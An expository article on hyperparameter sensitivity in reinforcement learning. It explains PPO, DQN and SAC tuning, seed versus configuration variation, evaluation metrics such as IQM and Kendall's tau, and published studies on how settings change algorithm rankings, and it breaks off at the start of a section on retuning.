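# Hyperparameter sensitivity in reinforcement learning, and how tuning with Tree-structured Parzen Estimators affects comparisons between agents

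## Algorithms, agents and the settings chosen before training

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. Before training starts, somebody has to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how large a correction the program makes after each error, and the final score can depend heavily on them. *Hyperparameter sensitivity* is how much an algorithm's performance depends on choosing these settings afresh for each task. Researchers often use an automatic tuner to search for good settings. A widely used one, the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), proposes settings that resemble earlier ones that scored well and differ from ones that scored badly. A difference in score between two learning methods may therefore come from the methods or from how well each was tuned.

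### The loop, the return and the training run

At each time step the agent (the learning program) receives an observation, say the pixels of a video game, and picks an action. The environment (the game) then produces a new observation and a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its *policy*, in modern systems usually a neural network. One stretch from a starting position to an end, such as a single game, is an *episode*, and the sum of the rewards in it is the *return*. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

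$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

A training run repeats the loop for a fixed number of steps, often millions, while the algorithm keeps adjusting the policy. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent trained in a maze where the only reward was 1 at the goal, with γ set to 0.99. In its first episode the agent found the goal by chance in under 200 steps, for a return just below 0.2. The next episode took so long that its return was almost zero. By the end of the run the agent reached the goal in 15 to 17 steps, for returns between 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 and 0.99¹⁷ = 0.84. A plot of these returns against time is a *learning curve*.

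Three algorithms come up again and again in work on tuning:

- **DQN** (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate, for every available action, the return that would follow from it. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and it learns from a store of past experience called a replay buffer.
- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, adjusts the policy directly. It collects a batch of experience, passes over it several times, and clips the training objective so that there is nothing to gain from pushing an action's probability far from its old value in one update.
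- **SAC** (soft actor-critic) learns a policy and a value estimate together from a replay buffer, and adds a bonus for keeping the actions somewhat random. Researchers use it mainly where actions are continuous quantities, such as the torque of a robot's joint.

### What somebody has to choose

A *hyperparameter* is a setting fixed before training, which training itself does not learn. The update rule of Q-learning, the ancestor of DQN, shows where such settings sit. After taking action *a* in state *x*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in state *x′*, the algorithm changes its estimate *Q* as follows:

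$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a') - Q(x,a)\,]$$

The algorithm learns the estimates *Q*. Its three hyperparameters are the learning rate α, the discount factor γ, and ε, the probability of taking a random action instead of the one that currently looks best.

In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) counted the hyperparameters of prominent algorithms and found that the number has grown a great deal.

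| Algorithm | Year | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1989 | 3 |
| DQN | 2013 | 16 |
| Rainbow (DQN with six later improvements) | 2017 | 25 |
| PPO | 2017 | 24 |
| SAC | 2018 | 22 |
| Agent57 (a later descendant of DQN) | 2020 | 34 |

The count excludes all choices about the neural network's architecture, such as the number of layers, their width and the activation function. A practitioner has to make those choices too, so the real number is higher. The figures are also somewhat approximate. Adkins and colleagues took them from tables in the original papers where those existed and otherwise from the documentation of popular implementations, and someone else might not count, for instance, PPO's two limits for clipping rewards as two settings. The count also doesn't show how many of the settings matter in practice.

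A *configuration* is one choice of values for all of an algorithm's hyperparameters. Each added hyperparameter multiplies the number of configurations to search. In their experiments, Adkins and colleagues varied only four of PPO's hyperparameters, with five values each, which gives 5⁴ = 625 configurations. Five values for each of PPO's 24 hyperparameters would give about 6 × 10¹⁶.

Runs with the same configuration can have different outcomes because the network starts from random weights, the agent takes some actions at random, and the environment may also be random. The *seed* is the number that starts the random number generator, and changing only the seed can lead to very different results. Fixing the seed does not always make a run repeatable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) points out that graphics processors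 and machine-learning software add randomness that the seed may not control.

### Why "PPO beats DQN" is not yet a claim

Adkins and colleagues define an agent as a pair, an algorithm together with a configuration. The algorithm leaves its hyperparameters open, and only the agent can run. (Usage varies. Patterson and colleagues call the pair a "fully-specified algorithm" and keep the word "agent" for the individual learner that comes out of one run, much as a breed of rat differs from a single rat.)

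The claim that PPO beats DQN on an Atari game can be tested only once the experimenter has specified a configuration for each algorithm, or a rule for choosing one, such as taking the published defaults or running the same search for both. A configuration includes a learning rate, a clipping range for PPO or a replay buffer size for DQN, and dozens of other values. In an invented example, two PPO configurations have average returns of 300 and 120, and two DQN configurations have average returns of 200 and 90. PPO wins three of the four possible comparisons and loses the fourth, 120 against 200. Neither algorithm's definition determines which comparison to use.

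Hyperparameter settings can also change which variant performs best within one algorithm family. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO's clipping with an alternative that penalises large policy changes, on seven simulated robotics tasks with three seeds each. Clipping achieved the highest normalised score, 0.82, when they set its range to 0.2. With a range of 0.3 it scored 0.70, below four of the seven penalty settings they tried, so they might have recommended the penalty if they had tested only that range.

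*On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) recounts a well-known case. In 2019 Kaiser and colleagues introduced the SimPLe algorithm and a benchmark that allows only 100,000 actions per Atari game, just under two hours of play. SimPLe outperformed Rainbow, then the state of the art. In the same year van Hasselt and colleagues retuned Rainbow for the short benchmark, changed nothing else about the algorithm, and outperformed SimPLe. The original result was correct for the two agents tested, but the ranking of the algorithms depended on Rainbow's settings.

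Each configuration that a tuner tests is a *trial*. The tuner trains an agent with that configuration on one or more seeds and gives the trial a score. The *tuning objective* is the score that the tuner is set to maximize. For example, if the objective is the mean return over three seeds and the runs return 90, 110 and 70, the trial scores 90.

### Turning runs into a number

Experimenters also choose which measure of return to use. The *final return* is the return at the end of training, usually averaged over the last episodes, while the *average return during learning* covers the whole learning curve. Suppose one agent returns 50, 80, 90, 90 and 90 at five equally spaced checks, and another returns 0, 20, 60, 100 and 120. The first has the better average, 80 against 60, but the second has the better final return, 120 against 90. Schulman and colleagues found that the ranking depended on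 the measure when they compared PPO with two older algorithms, ACER and A2C, on 49 Atari games. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 by average return over all of training, but ACER won 28 and PPO 19 by average return over the last 100 episodes. Both measures are valid, though the average over all of training rewards fast learning. A tuner that maximises one may well settle on different configurations than a tuner that maximises the other.

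Returns from different environments need a common scale before anyone can average them. With the settings that Adkins and colleagues list for each task, PPO averaged about 2,312 in Halfcheetah, a simulated running body, and about 33 in Swimmer, so a plain average of the two would ignore Swimmer almost entirely. *Score normalisation* picks two reference points for each environment and rescales:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{low reference}}{\text{high reference} - \text{low reference}}$$

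For Atari, the low reference is usually an agent that acts at random, and the high reference is an average human player. If random play earns 200 points and the human earns 1,200, an agent with 700 points gets a score of 0.5. Adkins and colleagues instead use the 5th and 95th percentiles of all the performances they observed in an environment. A score of 1 on their scale is near the top of what their experiment produced, and the performance needed to reach it would rise if they added a stronger algorithm. Scores on the two scales are therefore not comparable.

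Normalisation gives one score for every run on every environment, and researchers want to summarise these scores in a single figure. A single outlier can distort the mean. The scores 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 1.1 and 9.4 have a mean of 1.6, although seven of the eight are 1.1 or below. The *interquartile mean* (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest, which here gives (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.55. The median, 0.6, also resists the outlier, but it can miss changes in other scores. If the 0.1 and the 0.3 both fell to zero, the median would stay at 0.6, while the IQM would drop to about 0.48. Agarwal and colleagues, who recommended the IQM, also found that it needs fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement. However, the IQM leaves out the worst quarter of the runs as well as the best.

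The measure is now routine. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses it to rank three agents on the 100,000-action Atari benchmark. The paper gives the usual reason, which is that very high human-normalised scores on a few easy games, including Breakout and Boxing, would inflate the mean.

The last tool compares whole rankings. *Kendall's tau* looks at every pair of algorithms and asks whether two rankings put the pair in the same order:

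$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Suppose one experiment ranks four algorithms A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D. Only B and C have swapped, so five of the six pairs keep their order and Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values near 0. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) use tau in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* to measure how much a leaderboard of learning algorithms changes with the amount of tuning and the choice of tasks. Tau is less suitable when scores are noisy, because it depends only on order. A swap between two practically tied algorithms lowers tau as much as a swap between a very good one and a very bad one. For this reason, Obando-Ceron and colleagues built a different score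 for their own study that gives configurations with overlapping results the same rank.

### The formalism and the code

Researchers usually describe an algorithm in terms of a Markov decision process, a mathematical model made up of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. They then test a piece of software with particular settings, running on another piece of software. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argues that the field is careless about the step from one to the other, and that an algorithm's performance is often due mostly to its hyperparameters rather than its mathematical properties. He supports this with a handful of telling cases, including the SimPLe episode, but nobody has counted how common such cases are. In another case, DQN improved significantly when researchers replaced its optimiser,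 the routine that turns errors into changes to the network's weights, with a newer one.

Some of the settings that matter are not part of the algorithm. In many Atari games the player has several lives, and the software can end an episode either when a life is lost or only when the game is over. Castro trained DQN both ways and found that the choice can greatly change its performance. Among popular libraries, CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 end episodes when a life is lost by default, while Dopamine and Gymnasium do not. Someone who uses PPO from one library and DQN from another with default settings may be training them on different tasks without noticing. Castro also compared DQN with Rainbow on various subsets of the Atari games, using IQM with five seeds, and found that their ranking depended on the subset.

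Implementations of the same algorithm can perform differently even with identical hyperparameters. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained five implementations of DQN with the same hyperparameters on three Atari games and got clearly different learning curves. One likely cause was that Stable Baselines3 starts reducing the share of random actions immediately, whereas Dopamine waits. They then ran five implementations of PPO on 56 games. Three exceeded human performance in half of their training runs, and the other two in fewer than 15%. When they repeated a published comparison with a different implementation of one algorithm, two of the three conclusions they checked were reversed.

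## Why small changes in settings change what an agent learns

An agent's early behaviour affects the data it learns from later, so even a detail such as when DQN starts to reduce its random actions can matter. A badly chosen learning rate can also harm a program that learns to label photographs, but its photographs and labels stay the same whatever it does.

### The agent produces its own training data

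In an invented task, each episode is a single choice between two doors. Door A always gives a reward of 1. Door B gives 10 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so it is the better choice, with an average reward of 2.5. Because each episode ends after one choice, the agent uses the Q-learning update without the next-state term. It starts with an estimate of 2 for both doors and always picks the door with the higher estimate. It happens to try B first and gets nothing.

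With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for B falls from 2 to 1.8. The agent switches to A, whose estimate drops to 1.9, 1.81 and 1.73 over three visits, and then it returns to B. With a learning rate of 0.9, the estimate for B falls to 0.2. The estimate for A settles at 1, which is still higher, so the agent never opens B again. Both agents received the same first reward, but they then collect different data, and the second never collects the data that could correct its low estimate of B.

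Exploration helps the second agent less than one might expect. If it picks a door at random in 10% of episodes, it opens B about once in 20 episodes. When B gives a reward, the agent's estimate for B jumps to about 9 and it switches to B. The next time B gives nothing, the estimate falls to about 0.9, just below A's, and the agent leaves again. More exploration would bring it back to B more often without making it stay. The effect of exploration therefore depends on another setting, and somebody who tuned only the exploration rate might conclude that exploration hardly matters.

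### The targets move as well

In Q-learning, the target for each update is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a')$, which contains the agent's own estimate for the next state. Correcting one estimate with another is called *bootstrapping*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists three resulting difficulties for agents with neural networks: the data change with the policy, the targets change during training, and errors can feed into later errors.

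The discount factor, γ, affects how far such errors spread. Suppose the highest estimate in some state is too high by 10. With γ = 0.99, the target for the state one step earlier is too high by 9.9, and the error is still about 9 after spreading back ten steps. With γ = 0.9, it is about 3.5 after ten steps. But a low discount factor also shrinks correct information about distant rewards. A reward of 1 that is 100 steps away is worth 0.37 with γ = 0.99 and about 0.00003 with γ = 0.9, so an agent with γ = 0.9 can hardly learn to work towards it.

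The learning rate involves a similar compromise, because a low rate leaves the network fitting old targets and a high one makes it overreact to errors. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that if the rate is raised to help a network replace outdated features, the network may diverge or collapse before the agent has found a good policy. The paper conjectures that periodically raising the rate and then lowering it again would suit reinforcement learning.

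DQN addresses these problems with a replay buffer, which mixes old experience with new, and a *target network*. The target network is a copy of the main network that the algorithm refreshes only occasionally, so the targets stay fixed between refreshes. Both add hyperparameters, such as the buffer size and the interval between refreshes.

PPO's clipping range directly affects how far the policy moves in each round of updates. If an action has a probability of 0.10, a clipping range of 0.2 means the objective gives no benefit for raising it above 0.12 in one round. With a range of 0.3, that limit is 0.13. If five rounds in a row favour the action and the policy moves to the limit each time, the probability reaches 0.25 with the narrower range and 0.37 with the wider one. The agent collects its next batch of experience with these probabilities, so a wider range lets a lucky early batch shape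 more of the later data. A narrower range reduces this effect but also slows learning from good batches.

### The same task with smaller rewards

The effect of these settings depends on how large the rewards are. Some policies weight each action by exp(*Q*/*T*), where *Q* is the action's estimated value and the temperature *T* controls how random the choice is. SAC's bonus for randomness pushes its policy towards this form. With two actions whose values differ by Δ, the probability of picking the better one is

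$$P(\text{better}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

When the estimated values of two actions differ by 1 and the temperature is 1, the agent picks the better action 73% of the time. Dividing every reward by ten shrinks the gap to 0.1, and the agent then picks the better action only 52% of the time. The task is the same, because the ranking of policies does not change. But if reaching a goal takes five such choices in a row, the agent with the original rewards reaches it in 21% of attempts and the agent with the smaller rewards in 4%, so the second agent gets far less experience of the goal. If the original rewards are instead multiplied by ten, the agent picks the worse action only about once in 22,000 choices, and if its estimates are wrong, it will take a long time to correct them.

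Dividing the temperature by ten along with the rewards would restore the 73%, because only their ratio matters in this policy. A published temperature therefore means little without the reward scale used with it. Shrinking the rewards doesn't change which actions tabular Q-learning chooses if its estimates start at zero and a fixed share of its actions is random, because all the estimates shrink by the same factor and stay in the same order. The scale matters again when a neural network produces the estimates, since smaller rewards also mean smaller errors to learn from.

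Some researchers tune the reward scale like any other hyperparameter. For SAC, *Fast Population-Based Reinforcement Learning on a Single Machine* (2022) let the tuner multiply rewards by 0.1 to 10 while it also varied the discount factor, three learning rates and the target level of randomness. Researchers sometimes change the reward function itself. *On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) did this for three simulated robot tasks because its algorithm could not solve the original versions in preliminary tests.

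### The first well-known evidence

Researchers had noticed these effects before anyone measured them widely. A 2017 workshop paper, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, reported that results for the same baseline algorithms differed between papers, partly because the papers left out hyperparameters. A month later, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) made the problem widely known with *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They tested four algorithms for continuous control: PPO, TRPO (a predecessor of PPO that also limits policy changes), DDPG (which learns from a replay buffer) and ACKTR. They changed one setting at a time, left the rest at their defaults, and trained each version on five seeds for two million steps.

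One experiment changed the policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300 units. Both architectures were common in the literature. The table gives the mean final return and its standard error on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and on HalfCheetah.

| Algorithm | Hopper, 64 and 64 | Hopper, 400 and 300 | HalfCheetah, 64 and 64 | HalfCheetah, 400 and 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
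| PPO | 2790 ± 62 | 61 ± 33 | 2201 ± 323 | −1180 ± 444 |
| TRPO | 2828 ± 70 | 2909 ± 87 | 205 ± 256 | −155 ± 188 |
| DDPG | 1632 ± 459 | 1419 ± 313 | 4198 ± 606 | 5579 ± 354 |
| ACKTR | 1608 ± 66 | 2577 ± 529 | 2691 ± 231 | 2653 ± 408 |

PPO nearly matches TRPO on Hopper with the small network but fails completely with the large one. Switching from the small network to the large one raises DDPG's average on HalfCheetah. If a researcher used one network shape for all four algorithms, perhaps to make the comparison fair, the choice of shape would determine much of the result.

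Henderson and colleagues also found a possible reason for PPO's collapse. With the large network, each update changed the policy's action probabilities about 34 times as much, on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. They suggested that the larger network may need a different clipping range or learning rate. That is plausible, but they did not report that retuning restored the large network's performance. So the table gives the effect of changing network size while the other settings stay fixed, and it isn't evidence that PPO needs a small network.

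One study tested reward scale with DDPG, for which several earlier papers had multiplied rewards by 0.1. On HalfCheetah, the agent failed to learn when the factor was below 0.01. The effects of scaling were inconsistent across environments and changed when the network included layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside it. This suggests that part of the cause is how the network handles large and small numbers.

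Five seeds per version gave only weak evidence for the smaller differences in the study. Henderson and colleagues demonstrated this by training TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with the same configuration and averaging the runs in two groups of five. The two average curves were far enough apart to be mistaken for those of different algorithms. Variation between seeds could explain many of the other gaps in their results, but PPO's fall from 2790 to 61 is much too large.

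### Sweeping one setting at a time

Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, mapped the effects more systematically. They trained PPO, DQN and SAC on seven environments: two classic control problems (swinging up a pendulum and a two-link arm called Acrobot), two small grid worlds, and three simulated bodies that walk or run. They used DQN only on tasks with discrete actions and SAC only on tasks with continuous ones. They ran each setting with five seeds.

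The paper is inconsistent about the size of these sweeps. Its main text gives 11 hyperparameters for PPO, 8 for DQN and 7 for SAC, but its appendix lists sweep values for only three per algorithm, varied one at a time. For PPO, it lists ten learning rates, five weights for the bonus that rewards randomness, and ten clipping ranges. Running these 25 values with five seeds each gives the 125 runs per environment reported elsewhere in the paper, so the appendix is probably right.

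Eimer and colleagues then compared the best and worst values in each sweep. The worst value's result was within one standard deviation of the best value's in only 7 of 126 cases, and median performance fell by less than 20% in only 13. Nearly every hyperparameter they swept, including PPO's rarely tuned clipping range, could therefore greatly reduce performance in some cases if set badly.

These counts depend on how wide the sweeps were. The learning rates ran from 0.0000005 to 0.01, a factor of 20,000, and the clipping ranges included zero, where PPO gains almost nothing by changing its policy. The worst value in a range this wide is likely to perform poorly. The counts are therefore evidence that a careless choice hurts performance, but much weaker evidence of how much a reasonable choice that is slightly off would hurt it.

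The importance analysis used fANOVA, which fits a model of how the score depends on the hyperparameters and then divides the variation in the score among them. In each environment, one or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the variation, but they were not always the same ones. For PPO, the most important was the learning rate on Acrobot, the clipping range on the pendulum, and GAE lambda, which controls how far ahead PPO looks when it judges an action, on the grid worlds. This is compatible with the sweeps, because a setting can be harmless over most of its range and still ruin performance at one end. But because the important hyperparameters vary between environments, it is hard to know in advance which ones are safe to leave untuned.

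Eimer and colleagues also looked for interactions between pairs of hyperparameters on the pendulum and Acrobot tasks, and found almost no complex ones. This is encouraging for anyone who tunes many settings at once, but these are two of the simplest tasks in the study, and PPO's trouble with large networks on Hopper suggests that interactions can be strong elsewhere.

The feedback between policy and data cannot fully explain such results. Omi and colleagues studied *offline* learning, in which the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset without gathering its own data. They tuned with random search and TPE, and still found that scores varied more across configurations than across seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, or 83% after they removed outlying configurations. Some of their methods only copy recorded actions, so they don't bootstrap either. Most algorithms were sensitive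 mainly to one to three hyperparameters, and as in the work of Eimer and colleagues, these often changed from one dataset to the next. Part of the sensitivity in reinforcement learning is therefore ordinary sensitivity in training neural networks, and the feedback loop adds to it. None of these studies measured how much each contributes.

### Is "brittle" the right word?

Eimer and colleagues found that as a setting moved away from its best value, the mean return over five seeds mostly declined gradually. This is less dramatic than the sudden collapse suggested by reinforcement learning's reputation for being brittle. Configurations that ended well also tended to learn quickly from the start. The researchers concluded that it should be possible to tune these algorithms with the same tools as other machine-learning systems.

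Individual seeds behaved much worse. Some runs crashed partway through training, and some with mediocre configurations beat the best runs of configurations that were better on average. The spread was largest for middling configurations and smaller for the very best and very worst. Omi and colleagues found a similar concentration among the best quarter of configurations, where changing the configuration moved the score about as much as changing the seed.

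Average return can change smoothly with a hyperparameter even when individual runs are erratic. Suppose a run either succeeds and returns 1,000 or fails and returns 0, and the learning rate changes the probability of success. If three neighbouring learning rates succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of runs, their true averages are 800, 600 and 400, a gentle slope, although no single run returns anything between 0 and 1,000. Somebody who trains once at the first rate and once at the third will see the worse rate score higher 8% of the time and a tie 44% of the time.

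"Sensitive" therefore seems a better word than "brittle" for an algorithm's average performance on one task, though "brittle" is fair for single runs. Even the smooth averages may hide a narrow drop, because with five seeds the results of neighbouring values often overlapped, and successive learning rates in the sweep differed by a factor of two or five. Sometimes a setting hardly matters. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) varied PPO's learning rate while increasing the amount of data per update and found that the default generally did best, with no significant differences, although common advice is to retune the rate for larger batches.

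A change of task can disrupt learning more than a small change in a setting. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports on a PPO agent that learned to park a simulated car. The researchers tuned the agent for perpendicular parking. The same settings worked for diagonal parking but failed for parallel parking, even after the researchers adjusted the reward for the new manoeuvre. The agent reached similar performance only with different learning rates, larger experience buffers and minibatches, and longer training. Performance may well vary smoothly around the best settings for each manoeuvre, but the best settings for perpendicular parking lie in a region that works poorly for parallel parking.

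### Agents that also learn a model

A *model-based* agent learns to predict how its environment will respond and uses the predictions to plan, so it has more parts to configure, and they depend on each other. *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) studied one such algorithm, PETS, in which a group of neural networks predicts the next state and a planner uses them to simulate many sequences of actions and pick the most promising. The researchers mostly tuned either the settings for training the model or those of the planner, and left the others at values chosen by a human expert. Their three tuners, none of which was TPE, were random search, *population-based training* (which trains many agents side by side and replaces the worst with altered copies of the best), and a method that starts many short runs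 and continues the best.

The agent scored orders of magnitude higher with the best settings for training the model than with the worst, and most settings that random search tried led to almost no useful behaviour. Poor planner settings did less harm, because a weak planner can still get mediocre results from a good model, but no planner can do much with a model that predicts badly.

Automatically tuned agents earned 1.5 to 2 times the return of the hand-tuned ones on Hopper and about ten times as much on HalfCheetah. The expert had tuned the baseline settings for HalfCheetah and a pushing task, so the Hopper baseline used settings chosen for other tasks. On HalfCheetah, the different settings led some agents to learn to cartwheel instead of run. They built up so much speed that the simulator failed with a numerical overflow, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a bug in the environment.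 The tenfold gain therefore partly reflects a flaw in the simulator.

The best settings may also change during training. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain why in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*: as the agent collects data, its model becomes more accurate, so planning further ahead becomes more useful. In the Hopper experiments, the planning horizon of the best agents grew late in training. Zhang and colleagues also report that configurations that ranked high after short training often ranked differently after long training, and some correlations between the rankings were negative. However, each correlation is based on only 6 to 18 configurations, and none of the negative ones is statistically significant. The data are consistent with the best settings changing during training but do not establish that they do.

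### One changed setting in a network-defence task

In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) trained PPO to defend a simulated company network of 13 machines against an intruder. The agent can inspect machines, set up decoys, remove the intruder or restore a machine to a clean state. All rewards are penalties, from 0.1 for each compromised user machine to 10 each time the intruder disrupts the critical server, so the best possible return is zero. They started with the default settings of a popular library and made three variants that differed from the defaults only in the learning rate, the discount factor or the clipping range. They trained each version 20 times, four times as many runs as in the studies by Henderson and Eimer, with 2.5 million steps per run.

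The final results differed drastically. The default version and the one with altered clipping had mostly levelled off by the end of training. The versions with a different learning rate or discount factor were still improving, and their runs varied more. Some of the gap at 2.5 million steps may therefore come from slower learning and would narrow with longer training. Readers could not tell this from the final scores alone, and often they could not look up the settings either. Of the 66 security papers that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, 21 reported no hyperparameters and 24 reported only some.

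## How sensitivity is defined and measured

The PPO agents that defended the simulated network varied in two ways. Runs with identical settings ended differently, and changing one setting changed the typical result. Researchers call both of these sensitivity, and they also use the word for the need to tune an algorithm again for every new task. These are separate quantities:

- *Seed variation* is the spread of results when only the seed changes, for one configuration in one environment.
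- *Configuration variation* is the spread between the average results of different configurations in one environment.
- *Hyperparameter sensitivity*, in the strict sense, is how much performance an algorithm loses when it has to use one configuration in every environment.

An algorithm can be very sensitive in one sense and not at all in another. Suppose one of its 625 configurations returns 1,000 in every run of every environment, and the other 624 always return 0. Its results don't vary across seeds, and the good configuration never needs retuning for a new environment, but a configuration chosen at random would almost certainly return 0.

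### Seed variation

In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC on 59 simulated control tasks, with one fixed configuration per algorithm and 100 runs per task. They scored each run by its average return over all of training.

Most papers report a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true average. It describes how precisely the average is known, so it shrinks with more runs, even if the runs vary just as much. The standard deviation does describe spread, but the range within one standard deviation of the mean is a good summary only if the results roughly follow a bell curve. About 68% of Tanaka and Mahmood's results departed significantly from that shape.

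On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed and scored close to zero, but the range of one standard deviation around the mean did not include them. Suppose 70 of 100 runs return 800 and the other 30 return 0. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation is about 367, so the range goes from 193 to 927. It excludes every failed run and extends above the highest return. The 95% confidence interval for the mean, about 488 to 632, contains none of the runs.

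Tanaka and Mahmood propose a measure based on percentiles:

$$\text{variation} = \frac{\text{95th percentile} - \text{5th percentile}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{minimum score}}$$

If scores can go from 0 to 1,000, the invented agent has a variation of 80%. The next table gives the averages for PPO, SAC and two versions of TD-MPC, a model-based algorithm, on tasks scored on that scale.

| Algorithm | Training steps | Variation (21 tasks) | Median score (48 tasks) |
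|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 29.3% | 28.9% |
| SAC | 1 million | 19.9% | 26.4% |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 12.0% | 39.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 18.2% | 40.7% |

For comparison, the largest variation in their experiments with ordinary image-recognition networks was 5%. The variation column covers only 21 tasks because Tanaka and Mahmood left out the 27 on which even the 95th-percentile run of at least one algorithm scored below 200. An agent that never learns would look reliable because its scores barely vary.

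Each algorithm was tested in only one configuration, so the table compares four particular agents, and a different PPO configuration might vary less. Normalising the signals inside the networks reduced PPO's variation but left SAC's mostly unchanged. High variation doesn't always make agents hard to compare. On five Atari games, DQN and Rainbow varied by similar amounts, 17% and 14%, but Rainbow's near-worst runs generally beat DQN's near-best ones.

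Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that using the 5th and 95th percentiles is a compromise. If 4 runs in 100 fail and the other 96 return 800, the measured variation is zero. Rare failures are also easy to miss when there are few runs. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs do very badly on Puddle World, a small navigation task. At that rate, ten runs include no such failure about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend a *tolerance interval*, which also describes the range that covers, say, 90% of runs, but is wider when there are fewer runs to estimate it from. Tanaka and Mahmood consider it rigorous but harder to interpret.

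### Configuration variation

The simplest way to examine configuration variation is to plot average return against one hyperparameter and keep the others fixed, as Eimer and colleagues did in their sweeps. The shape of the curve depends on which values the experimenter tries. Suppose an algorithm has these averages:

| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
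| Average return | 300 | 700 | 800 | 650 | 100 |

Testing only 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 produces a sharp peak, which would make the algorithm look very sensitive, while testing the middle three values produces returns between 650 and 800, which might make it look robust. If the sweep stops at 0.001, the best result is at the edge of the range, and a higher rate might be better still. Patterson and colleagues advise extending the range then, and adding values wherever the curve changes sharply. They also point out that showing an algorithm is *in*sensitive is hard, because it takes a wide range with many values in between, and possibly several environments.

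A curve for one hyperparameter also leaves out interactions between hyperparameters, such as a suspected one between PPO's clipping range and network size. Testing every combination soon takes too much compute, so Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, drew whole configurations at random instead.

They wanted to know how well an algorithm works when nobody tunes it for the task. Researchers usually tune an agent first and then report its score, which leaves out the effort of tuning. Their extreme example is an algorithm whose hyperparameters include every parameter of its policy. Tuning would then do all the learning, but the score would be attributed to the algorithm.

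Tuned performance and average performance across configurations can rank algorithms in opposite orders. Jordan and colleagues write that tuned performance shows "what an algorithm can achieve not what it is likely to achieve". For example, suppose algorithm X returns 100 with a tenth of its configurations and 0 with the rest, while algorithm Y returns 90 with all of them. X scores higher after tuning (100 versus 90), but Y scores higher on average with random configurations (90 versus 10).

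Their experiment covered 11 algorithms and 15 small environments, with 10,000 runs for each pair, or 1.65 million in all. Each run used a new configuration from fixed ranges and slightly different environment dynamics. Nearly every algorithm could perform close to the optimum with good settings. The algorithms differed mainly in how often they did so and how often they diverged, meaning their estimates grew out of control.

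An algorithm's overall score was roughly the share of a reference algorithm's runs that it beat, with the environments weighted so that no algorithm could benefit from an over-represented type of task. Q-learning and the closely related Sarsa scored highest, at 0.44 and 0.46, when they used Parl2, a method that adapts the learning rate during training. The next best algorithm scored 0.16. PPO scored lowest, at 0.05, but its confidence interval overlapped those of all the other algorithms except the top two, even with 10,000 runs per environment. On the continuous tasks, all the algorithms used linear functions instead of neural networks, so the result is weak evidence about PPO as people normally use it.

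Random sampling has a similar weakness to the curves, because someone has to choose the ranges. If most of a range works very badly for one algorithm and reasonably well for another, the choice of range largely determines their ranking. Adkins and colleagues add that practitioners don't pick configurations at random.

The method also mixes configuration variation with seed variation, since each run changes both. If *G* is the return and *h* the configuration, the total variance in a fixed environment splits into two parts:

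$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}_h[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid h)] + \mathrm{Var}_h(\mathbb{E}[G \mid h])$$

The first part is the average variance between seeds, and the second is the variance between the configurations' true averages. An experimenter can separate them only by running each configuration with several seeds. Omi and colleagues did this in their offline experiments, so they could compare the two.

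### The need to retune

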